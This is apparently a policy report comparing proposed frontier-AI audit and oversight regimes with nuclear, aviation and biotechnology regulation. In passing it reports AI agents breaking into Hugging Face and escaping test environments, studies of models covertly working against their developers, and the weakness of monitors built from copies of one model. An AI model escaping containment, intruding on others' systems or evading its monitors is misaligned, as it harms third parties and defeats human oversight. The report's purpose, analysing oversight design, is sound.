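The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors the strongest legal right to information. It lets them see unredacted versions of everything the law requires the developer to publish. However, the developer can make them read the documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Some of these precautions are sensible for material that could help someone steal a model, but a ban on notes would make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding a year later.

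The Illinois audit also covers only whether the developer complied with its duties under one section of the act, chiefly to write a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses the thresholds in the framework. It could decide, for example, that a model needs extra safeguards only if it can take over ten hospital networks at once. If the developer tests for that and does what it promised, the auditor can report full compliance, even if the model can take over nine. The auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's processes, but the law does not require anyone to judge whether ten was a reasonable threshold.

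The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report, so the state learns less than the auditor does. The developer must state a reason for the redactions, such as protecting trade secrets or national security.

Under the accord, by contrast, auditors have no legal right to see anything. OpenAI has nevertheless promised its evaluators access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. These studies address the gravest risks more directly than an audit of paperwork would, and some of the work covers models that OpenAI has not released.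 But OpenAI decided what to offer and could offer less next time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the results from different companies may not be comparable.

### What a professional body could add

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the question, but the gap in oversight is real. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, much as an engineer seals a drawing. The auditor needs no licence to do so, however, and the audit provisions create no register from which the state could remove a careless auditor.

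AB 1405 makes provisions for licensed accountants that it doesn't make for licensed engineers. It treats accountants as meeting its rules on independence if they follow the professional standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, including its code of conduct. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates. Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy.

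This makes some sense, because auditors of company accounts have long checked whether internal controls work as described. An accountant can establish that two people had to approve a test and that both did, but judging whether the test network would have contained the agents requires an engineer. An accountancy firm can hire one. Under the Illinois law, auditors are expected to employ or contract people with expertise in the safety of frontier models, but nobody has defined what such a person must know.

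An engineering society could supply that definition. IEEE and ACM could write a syllabus for technical auditors and examine candidates on containment, access controls, logging and how to read records of what agents did. California's agency must consider the work of standards bodies when it writes its criteria under SB 813. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency could accept a pass in the exam as evidence of competence. IEEE already trains assessors for its own certification programme, though it does not cover dangerous capabilities. Unlike the software exam of 2013, this one would be in demand, because audit firms want credentials they can show to customers and regulators.

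Accountancy's history gives less support to letting a profession discipline its own auditors. Until 2002, accountants largely supervised the quality of one another's audits of American public companies, and the large firms reviewed each other. Arthur Andersen approved accounts in which the energy company Enron hid large debts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Deloitte, another large firm, reviewed Andersen and gave it a favourable opinion weeks after Enron went bankrupt. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects them regularly and can bar them from the work. State boards still license individual accountants, and the profession still writes the licensing exam.

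AB 1405 gives California's agency part of that board's role by letting it remove auditors from the register after giving them a chance to respond. But the law provides for an investigation only after someone reports a violation, and the auditor and the developer that paid for the audit are best placed to notice that an AI audit was lenient.

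## What does the oversight of nuclear power and nuclear weapons show?

American nuclear power still depends on engineers and operators for much of its oversight, whereas accountants lost much of their power to police themselves after Enron. Engineering societies write many of the technical rules for reactors, and the companies that run reactors inspect one another. Both do so under a government regulator that can close a plant. In overseeing nuclear weapons, by contrast, international inspectors have used information from intelligence agencies.

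### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, developed reactors and, from 1954, licensed the reactors that private companies built. In October 1974, President Ford signed a law that broke up the AEC. Its two successors started in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development work and later became part of the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection.

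Congress had more than one reason for splitting the AEC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill, devotes much of its space to energy research, which the committee wanted to bring together during an energy crisis. The committee also wanted to answer "growing criticism" that the AEC could not properly regulate an industry while promoting it. The final law, U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), includes a finding that separating the two roles was in the public interest.

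The committee called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969, the division received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC budgeted for civilian reactors, or 3.8%. By 1974, it received $54 million of $386 million, or 14%. Funding per plant more than doubled over that period, even though the number of plants in operation, under construction or planned grew from 104 to 247. But the division still had only 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and one laboratory, worth $1.7 million of the AEC's $9.7 billion in technical facilities.

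Money was part of the problem, but the AEC's commissioners also spent so much time on development that they left daily regulation to a subordinate. Development staff managed reactor safety research, and contractors did most of it in AEC facilities. The Nixon administration's bill would have kept the regulatory division as it was under a new name, and the new body would have had to borrow researchers or hire contractors. The committee instead gave the new body its own research office and guaranteed it access to the development agency's information and facilities.

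The separation preserved expertise, because nearly all of the new commission's staff came from the old one. The committee also noticed that even regulators can neglect one danger while attending to another. An internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-grade material against theft "entirely inadequate", partly because reactor safety got more attention. The committee therefore proposed separate directors of equal rank for safety and for security.

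The split did not make the NRC strict. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. In 2001, the NRC let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for cracks, and the NRC's inspector general later concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner money. Combining promotion and regulation can still be worse. Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster partly on collusion between regulators and the plant's owner.

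CAISI has a conflict of interest much like the AEC's, because its duties include helping American companies dominate international standards. The complaint about the commissioners' attention applies more to the NSA, whose director runs both a spy agency and a military command. Reviewing AI models will probably be a small part of that work.

### How an engineering rule reaches a reactor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first boiler code in 1915, after decades of fatal explosions, and later extended it to reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main rule on technical standards, *Codes and standards* in the Code of Federal Regulations, incorporates editions of ASME's construction code from 1963 to 2021 by reference, which makes them binding.

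The requirement to inspect the lid, or head, of a reactor vessel is a good example. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, control rods pass through dozens of nozzles in the head. If a nozzle cracks, the coolant that leaks out contains boric acid, which corrodes steel. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the head, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The requirement then developed in five stages:

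1. The NRC ordered owners to examine their vessel heads. NRC's *Reactor Pressure Vessel Head and Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2005) instructed its inspectors on how to review those examinations.
2. An ASME subcommittee wrote a more permanent version, Code Case N-729-1, which EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes as defining the requirements for examining the nozzles. A code case is usually a voluntary alternative to part of the code.
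3. The NRC (2008) incorporated the code case into its regulations, with conditions.
4. ASME kept revising the text. It approved version N-729-6 in March 2016, and the NRC gave owners until June 2021 to adopt it.
5. The plant's owner has the examinations done, and a government inspector checks a sample. NRC's *Inservice Inspection Activities* (2023) allows about 20 hours for this at each reactor. An earlier version of the NRC procedure traces the check to the task force that studied Davis-Besse.

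The NRC's conditions change what the engineers wrote. For vessel heads, the conditions set a deadline for the first full examination and require owners to correct some surface marks larger than ASME's construction code allows. For a similar code case on pipe welds, the Code of Federal Regulations forbids owners to rely on two of ASME's paragraphs about how much of a weld to examine, and requires them to tell the NRC promptly if a known flaw has grown larger than they predicted. An owner may propose a different method but must get the NRC's approval before using it.

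The same rule gives IEEE a smaller role. Its standard 603 sets out what a reactor's safety systems must do, including the electronics that shut the reactor down. The NRC adopted the 1991 edition in 1999, and it was still binding in July 2026. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed to replace that edition with one IEEE had approved more than seven years earlier.

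The new edition of IEEE's standard has a clause on common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several safeguards at once. For example, a reactor's four separate shutdown channels may all fail together if they run the same faulty software. The NRC would make binding only the clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address such failures. It would treat the rest, which covers how to address them, as guidance, because its own policy allows methods that IEEE's list leaves out. An AI developer that uses copies of one model to monitor each other could face the same kind of failure.

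Incorporating a standard by reference makes the full requirements harder for the public to read. Anyone can read the NRC's rule online, but a person who wants to read the IEEE standard it cites must buy a copy or make an appointment at the NRC's library in Maryland, which the NRC considers reasonable access.

The arrangement also depends on what the government wants from its regulator. In July 2026, the NRC proposed the biggest change to reactor licensing in decades. Announcing the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* reports that companies could ask to depart from more of the standards incorporated into NRC regulations. This could remove rules that no longer make sense, but NRC staff would also have to judge more proposals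 themselves.

The NRC has a quicker way to approve uncontroversial standards. It approved a group of ASME code cases without conditions in a rule that would take effect automatically unless someone sent significant objections (NRC, 2025). An AI regulator could do the same with a standard for logging what agents do, and take longer over a disputed standard for containing them.

The sequence of events after Davis-Besse matters even more for AI. The NRC issued an order first and replaced it with the engineers' text years later. European legislators, by contrast, postponed many of the AI Act's duties when the technical standards were late. A regulator that can issue its own temporary rule can stop a dangerous practice before a committee agrees.

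### The operators' own inspectors

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced workers from other plants, who watch the staff work and look for bad habits that may not break any law. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The visitors are hard to fool because they run similar plants, and they take good ideas home.

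Chief executives had several reasons to care about the ratings. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO's first years, described annual meetings at which its president revealed the ratings to all the chief executives together. None of them wanted to be last in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also took the ratings into account, so a bad one could cost a company money. Above all, the companies, which Rees called hostages of each other, believed that another serious accident at any plant might turn the public against every plant.

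Those pressures were sometimes not enough. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the company's directors, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem before the shutdown, but its criticism had far more effect once the plant was losing money every day.

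American reactors became more reliable and shut down unexpectedly much less often during INPO's first two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though better equipment, new NRC rules and the utilities' interest in selling more electricity also contributed. At Davis-Besse, neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's inspectors noticed the corrosion in time, and workers discovered it while repairing a nozzle.

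INPO's openness with its members also depends on secrecy from outsiders. It does not publish its ratings or plant evaluations. When a campaign group sought some of the safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them. The judges feared that companies would otherwise share less. That concern is reasonable, but the ruling left people who lived near a reactor unable to read what the plant's best-informed critics thought. A similar body for AI would leave hospitals and other customers in the same position unless the regulator published its own findings.

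### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the IAEA check. In practice, the inspectors checked that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still where Iraq had said it was, and most of it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in buildings it had not declared, some of them on a site that the inspectors visited.

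The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and an Iraqi defector and American satellite images helped them decide where to look. In June, inspectors followed a convoy and photographed large magnets for separating uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September, Iraq held another team in a car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give up documents about the weapons programme.

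Intelligence agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme too. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than 20. Analysts had not expected Iraq to use electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. The intelligence became much more useful once inspectors could visit a suspicious building, take samples and tell the analysts whether they were right.

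The IAEA became more willing to use information from member states and, from 1997, asked them to accept a protocol that gave inspectors wider access and let them take environmental samples. In North Korea in 1992, the inspectors' own chemical analysis contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. American satellite photographs then pointed to two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused to let the inspectors in, and the agency could not compel it to, despite having good evidence. North Korea soon announced that it would leave the treaty.

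Iraq is also the best example of inspectors correcting intelligence agencies. In 2002, the American government claimed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. Its evidence included aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for uranium centrifuges, and reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy doubted the claim about the tubes, but most of the intelligence community overruled them.

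IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003, they had made 218 inspections at 141 sites. On that day the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets. The documents describing a uranium sale from Niger were forgeries, and one carried the name of a minister who had left office years before.

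The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. An American search after the war confirmed that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The inspectors had been right, but governments were free to ignore them. Their public report still let other countries compare the American claims with evidence gathered in Iraq before the war began.

### Plutonium and computer chips

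Inspectors can weigh plutonium. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, the Atomic Energy Commission accepted in 1974 that skilled terrorists could make a credible bomb with 44 pounds of it. The committee also heard testimony that half as much would be enough. Whatever the exact amount, anyone making a plutonium bomb has to obtain the physical material, which can't be downloaded.

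The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, and Belfield argues for treating it that way in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The largest models need at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of equipment on the international list of nuclear export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in making advanced chips.

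Belfield assumes that better models will continue to need more computing power, and says that his proposals would be much less compelling if they did not. Even if the assumption holds for the best models, inspectors could miss other dangerous ones. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given skill by two-thirds each year. A model that can break into hospital networks and takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. Inspectors who watched only for training runs above 10^26 operations would miss it. Once someone had trained the model, a thief could copy it without a large data centre.

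Engineers also had more time to prepare for reactors than they have had for advanced AI. When ASME wrote its first nuclear code, it already had about half a century of experience with boilers, and steel behaves much the same from one reactor to the next. Regulators were still arguing in 1974 about whether emergency cooling would work, but they understood what they were trying to cool. Researchers still cannot reliably explain why an AI agent attacks a stranger's computer, and the agent's successor may behave differently.

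The American government built the first reactors and owned the country's bomb material, and private companies entered later with its permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited experts from the Atomic Energy Commission. In AI, private companies employ most of the experts and own most of the models, and they would have to share both with any new regulator.

These differences do little to weaken the case against having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. That case is about money, attention and careers, and it applies at least as well to a government that wants to win an AI race as it did to one that wanted more nuclear power. A separate AI regulator would be harder to staff than the NRC was, which is a reason to give it its own researchers and computers.

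Incorporation by reference, in which a regulator makes an engineering standard binding by citing it, would also work for AI, but only where engineers can already write lasting rules, such as for logs and isolated test networks. A standard for whether a model will obey its developer would currently be guesswork, and a regulator that cited it would force companies to follow it anyway.

INPO would be much harder to copy. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could let engineers from other plants visit without losing customers to them. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things very valuable to Google. AI companies also have no regulator with a general power to close them and no mutual insurer that rates their safety. An accident at one company might bring stricter rules for all, but it might also send customers to the others. Rival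 developers could still warn each other about dangerous test methods, since a warning reveals less than a full inspection.

Intelligence would help inspectors most with projects that nobody has declared. A large data centre is easy to photograph but may be hard to identify. American analysts did not recognise Iraq's main uranium separation plant, which was also a large building. From the outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions, so someone would have to go in and check. Within the United States, legal limits on spying on American companies make compulsory reporting and inspection better tools than secret surveillance.

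### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, and Sam Altman made the comparison again at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that the world might need a similar body to coordinate its response to AI, but did not propose anything like the detailed powers that some researchers have in mind.

Belfield would start with national rules. Before a large training run, a developer would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as the owners of nuclear plants do. Later, the developer might also need a regulator's approval before starting the run. These rules would cover the period before release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

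An International AI Agency would then check that each country enforced such rules, first through the existing network of government AI institutes and later through inspections of data centres. In one method he describes, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The method protects trade secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, but this also means the auditor cannot tell what the chip is doing.

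Belfield gives intelligence agencies and standards bodies supporting roles, and neither would decide whether a model could be released. Developers might need the agencies' help to protect models against foreign spies, because in 2024 no company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Standards bodies would help to develop tests and methods of risk assessment.

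His agency would both spread the benefits of AI and check compliance. The IAEA has similarly promoted nuclear energy and inspected it since 1957. States accepted inspections partly because they expected help with reactors and medicine in return. The IAEA's conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's was, because it does not build its own power stations or compete with the countries it inspects. An AI agency that trained frontier models itself would lose that advantage.

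In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. They doubted that treaties alone would restrain rival powers, and expected states to threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects to deter one another from seizing a decisive lead. Intelligence agencies would have to find those projects first, and a mistake like the one about Iraq's aluminium tubes could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre.

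In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building it until it could be made safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some kinds of research. The researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for this and that better training methods could make the limits less effective.

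Belfield proposes to address the problem of will by barring countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency has certified their rules. This would give the agency a penalty that the IAEA lacked in North Korea, at least against countries that need imports. It would be much less of a threat to the United States, whose companies design most of those chips and train many of the leading models.

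## What does aviation safety show?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the kind of power that the IAEA lacked in North Korea. A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the FAA certifies its design, and the FAA can later ground every aircraft of that type. But it leaves two important jobs largely to others. RTCA, a private standards organisation, writes the main standard for aircraft software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

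### A software standard that companies may decline

RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, wrote the standard, DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software meets the regulations. Manufacturers may propose another method, but those that choose DO-178C must follow every part that applies. The FAA's approach is looser than that of the nuclear regulator, which makes standards binding. Most manufacturers use DO-178C anyway, because they know in advance what evidence the FAA will accept.

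The amount of work depends on how much harm the software could do. Engineers first assess the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, then assign the software a level from A to E. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
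| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Holloway explains in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that at level D, testers only have to show that their tests cover the software's high-level requirements. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, they have to show that a change in height alone can turn the warning on or off, and that a change in wheel position alone can too.

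Testing alone cannot show that level A software meets its target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. They therefore also need evidence about how the programmers built the software. AI evaluators have the same problem. They would need about 3 million realistic runs without an attack to show, with the same confidence, that an agent attacks strangers in fewer than one run in a million.

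Much of the evidence about how programmers built the software consists of tracing. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how tracing works at level A. Engineers trace each requirement forward, through more detailed requirements, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and code without one counts as a fault even if it works.

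### What a neural network lacks

Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to recognise runways in camera images. Engineers can require the network to recognise a runway in the rain, but they can't identify which part of it does this, because training adjusts millions of numbers together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee working on this problem, describes the resulting design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

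SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards, set up the committee with EUROCAE in 2019. SAE's first ballot on the draft standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October its page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. Regulators will probably accept the finished version in the same way as they accept DO-178C, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

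European regulation is not far ahead. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the EU's aviation regulator proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to public comments on them in September 2026.

The draft standard replaces some of the tracing with evidence about the training data and measured performance. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves reinforcement learning, which developers use to train AI agents, to a later edition, so it will not cover frontier agents even once it is published. It also excludes information security.

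The committee's most useful idea for AI oversight may be to limit where companies can use learned models. The draft applies only up to level C, so nobody can use it to justify a model whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Engineers cannot fully show that a learned model is correct, so they restrict the harm it can do. Similarly, a hospital could let an AI agent schedule appointments but not control drug pumps.

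This works less well for a model that can act in many places. A runway detector stays in its aircraft, but AI agents broke out of test environments in July 2026. Designers can add monitors and other barriers, but a review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that no single method is enough at every level of risk.

Zietsman, who promotes his own framework, suggests applying aviation's rules to the written instructions a company gives an AI agent, instead of to the model. This could expose instructions too vague to test, but would not show that the agent follows them.

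Aviation suggests that engineering standards from a body such as IEEE could be valuable but slow to write. The last revision of DO-178 took seven years, from December 2004 to November 2011, even though it dealt mostly with familiar methods. That pace is tolerable for airliners, which stay in production for decades.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. In March 2019, its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do everything itself.

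The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the certificate for an older aircraft. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA at first kept most of the certification plans, but by late 2016 it had handed most of them to Boeing staff who acted for the agency. These staff also handled much of the approval of MCAS, a new flight-control program.

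MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing originally designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed and allowed it to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A faulty reading from one sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

Key FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become, including those who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The safety assessment Boeing had given the agency still contained the lower limit. The officials also did not know about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency.

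Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

The software seems to have done what its specification required, so tracing the code back to its requirements would not have revealed the danger. The specification was unsafe, partly because Boeing assumed pilots would react within seconds. Nine months before the first crash, Holloway and Graydon (2018) had pointed out in *Explicate ’78* that DO-178C depends on sound requirements and a separate safety process.

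A House investigation blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, Boeing's influence over the FAA, and the divided loyalties of Boeing employees who acted for the regulator, which it called "conflicted representation" (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, but an international panel of regulators had also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software.

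Delegation explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in a law of December 2020:

- The FAA has to approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it.
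- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA has to review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features.
- Managers face penalties for interfering with employees who act for the FAA, and whistleblowers have more protection.

It is too early to know how well the law works. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The blowout was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about the new design rules, but it shows that the FAA was still missing serious problems at Boeing.

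The MAX case shows that delegation can be circular, because a regulator should keep the most dangerous items for itself but often learns from the company which items are dangerous. An AI overseer would have the same problem, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may have loyalties as divided as those of Boeing's staff. The late change to MCAS is also a warning for AI, because developers often keep training a model after outsiders have tested an early version. An overseer can delegate routine checks, but it needs enough experts of its own to notice when a change requires a new assessment.

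### Investigators who do not regulate

The FAA's own decisions may be among the causes of a crash, so a different body, the NTSB, investigates. The NTSB started in 1967 within the same department as the FAA, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. It can compel companies to provide evidence, but it cannot fine them or ground their aircraft. The FAA must respond to the NTSB's recommendations but may reject them.

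American law bars people who sue over a crash from using the NTSB's report as evidence, so companies have less reason to fight over the report's wording. The NTSB invites the manufacturer's engineers to help with an investigation because they know the aircraft best, but it keeps lawyers out and writes the conclusions itself. An AI investigator would need similar help from the developer's engineers.

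The CIA helped investigate the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. Many suspected a bomb or missile, so the FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's. At the FBI's request, CIA analysts studied the witnesses' accounts and concluded that the streak of light many had reported was the burning aircraft, not a missile. The FBI showed the public a CIA animation of this in 1997. The NTSB later agreed that no missile was involved and found that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded.

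The CIA was right on the main point, but its involvement made some people more suspicious, and people who believe in a cover-up still attack its animation. The NTSB's conclusion had the advantage of a large file of evidence that the public could examine.

Intelligence analysts could likewise help an AI investigator work out whether a foreign state had tampered with a model. The NSA would be less suited to leading the investigation. If a model it had reviewed later brought down a hospital's network, the agency would have to judge its own work and might be unable to publish the evidence.

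### The reports that pilots send to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. Connell (2016), who directed NASA's reporting programme, says the FAA heard about the near miss, whereas NASA (2021) mentions only a report to the airline. Either way, there was no system for warning other airlines.

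The NTSB recommended a safety reporting system, and the FAA set one up in 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). But pilots had good reason to be wary of it, because the FAA could suspend their licences and a report might amount to a confession. In April 1976, NASA took over receiving the reports. It had no power to punish pilots and already employed specialists in human error.

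NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA could not have offered immunity alone. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, had to fight a "significant bureaucratic battle" to get strong immunity.

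The number of reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total since 1976 at more than 2 million, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common those hazards are, because people choose what to report and those who want immunity have an extra reason to report.

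An intelligence agency would probably protect the names of AI engineers who report problems, but it might have trouble persuading them to report. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, and some would hesitate to confess a security mistake to an agency that hunts for spies. NASA's aviation safety reports prevent accidents only because other people can read them, whereas an intelligence agency might classify a report or keep a software flaw secret for its own use.

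An engineering society might win engineers' trust more easily than an intelligence agency, and it would have more reason to publish. It would still need regulators and prosecutors to promise leniency. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, where a report could have come from any of thousands of pilots. With so few frontier developers, colleagues could often guess who had written about an escaped agent.

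### Learning from crashes

Airliner crashes killed more than 2,000 people worldwide in 1972 and fewer than 100 in 2023, although airlines flew far more passengers by then. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed. Much of the improvement came from studying crashes. Each crash was terrible but limited, so there was time to change other aircraft before the next one. Flight 514, for example, flew into a mountain while still under its crew's control. Such crashes were once among the most common kinds, but Holloway reports that software-based warning systems have nearly eliminated them.

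An AI overseer may not get decades of limited accidents to learn from. An engineered disease could spread around the world before anyone finished an investigation. Investigators might learn less even from a smaller AI accident than from a plane crash. The NTSB often takes a year or more to explain a crash, and an AI developer might replace its model in that time. Thousands of copies of a model can also share the same fault and fail on the same day.

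AI investigators have one advantage over air crash investigators. If a developer has kept the model and good logs, investigators can rerun the model in a simulation of the incident hundreds of times, varying one detail at a time. The AI incidents of 2026 were small enough to study this way.

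## What does the oversight of biotechnology show?

The biologists who first moved genes between species tried to agree on rules before anyone was hurt. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria the ability to make new toxins or resist antibiotics, and putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but scientists apparently observed it until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

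About 150 people, most of them biologists, attended the Asilomar conference. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. It also recommended that scientists not do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

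The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Each institution it funds must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) reports that there were 1,362 such committees in 2019. Under the guidelines Jordan describes, a scientist can buy genetically modified mice without telling the committee, but needs its approval before testing many kinds of modified microbes on animals. Making a germ resistant to a drug that doctors need also requires approval from NIH's director.

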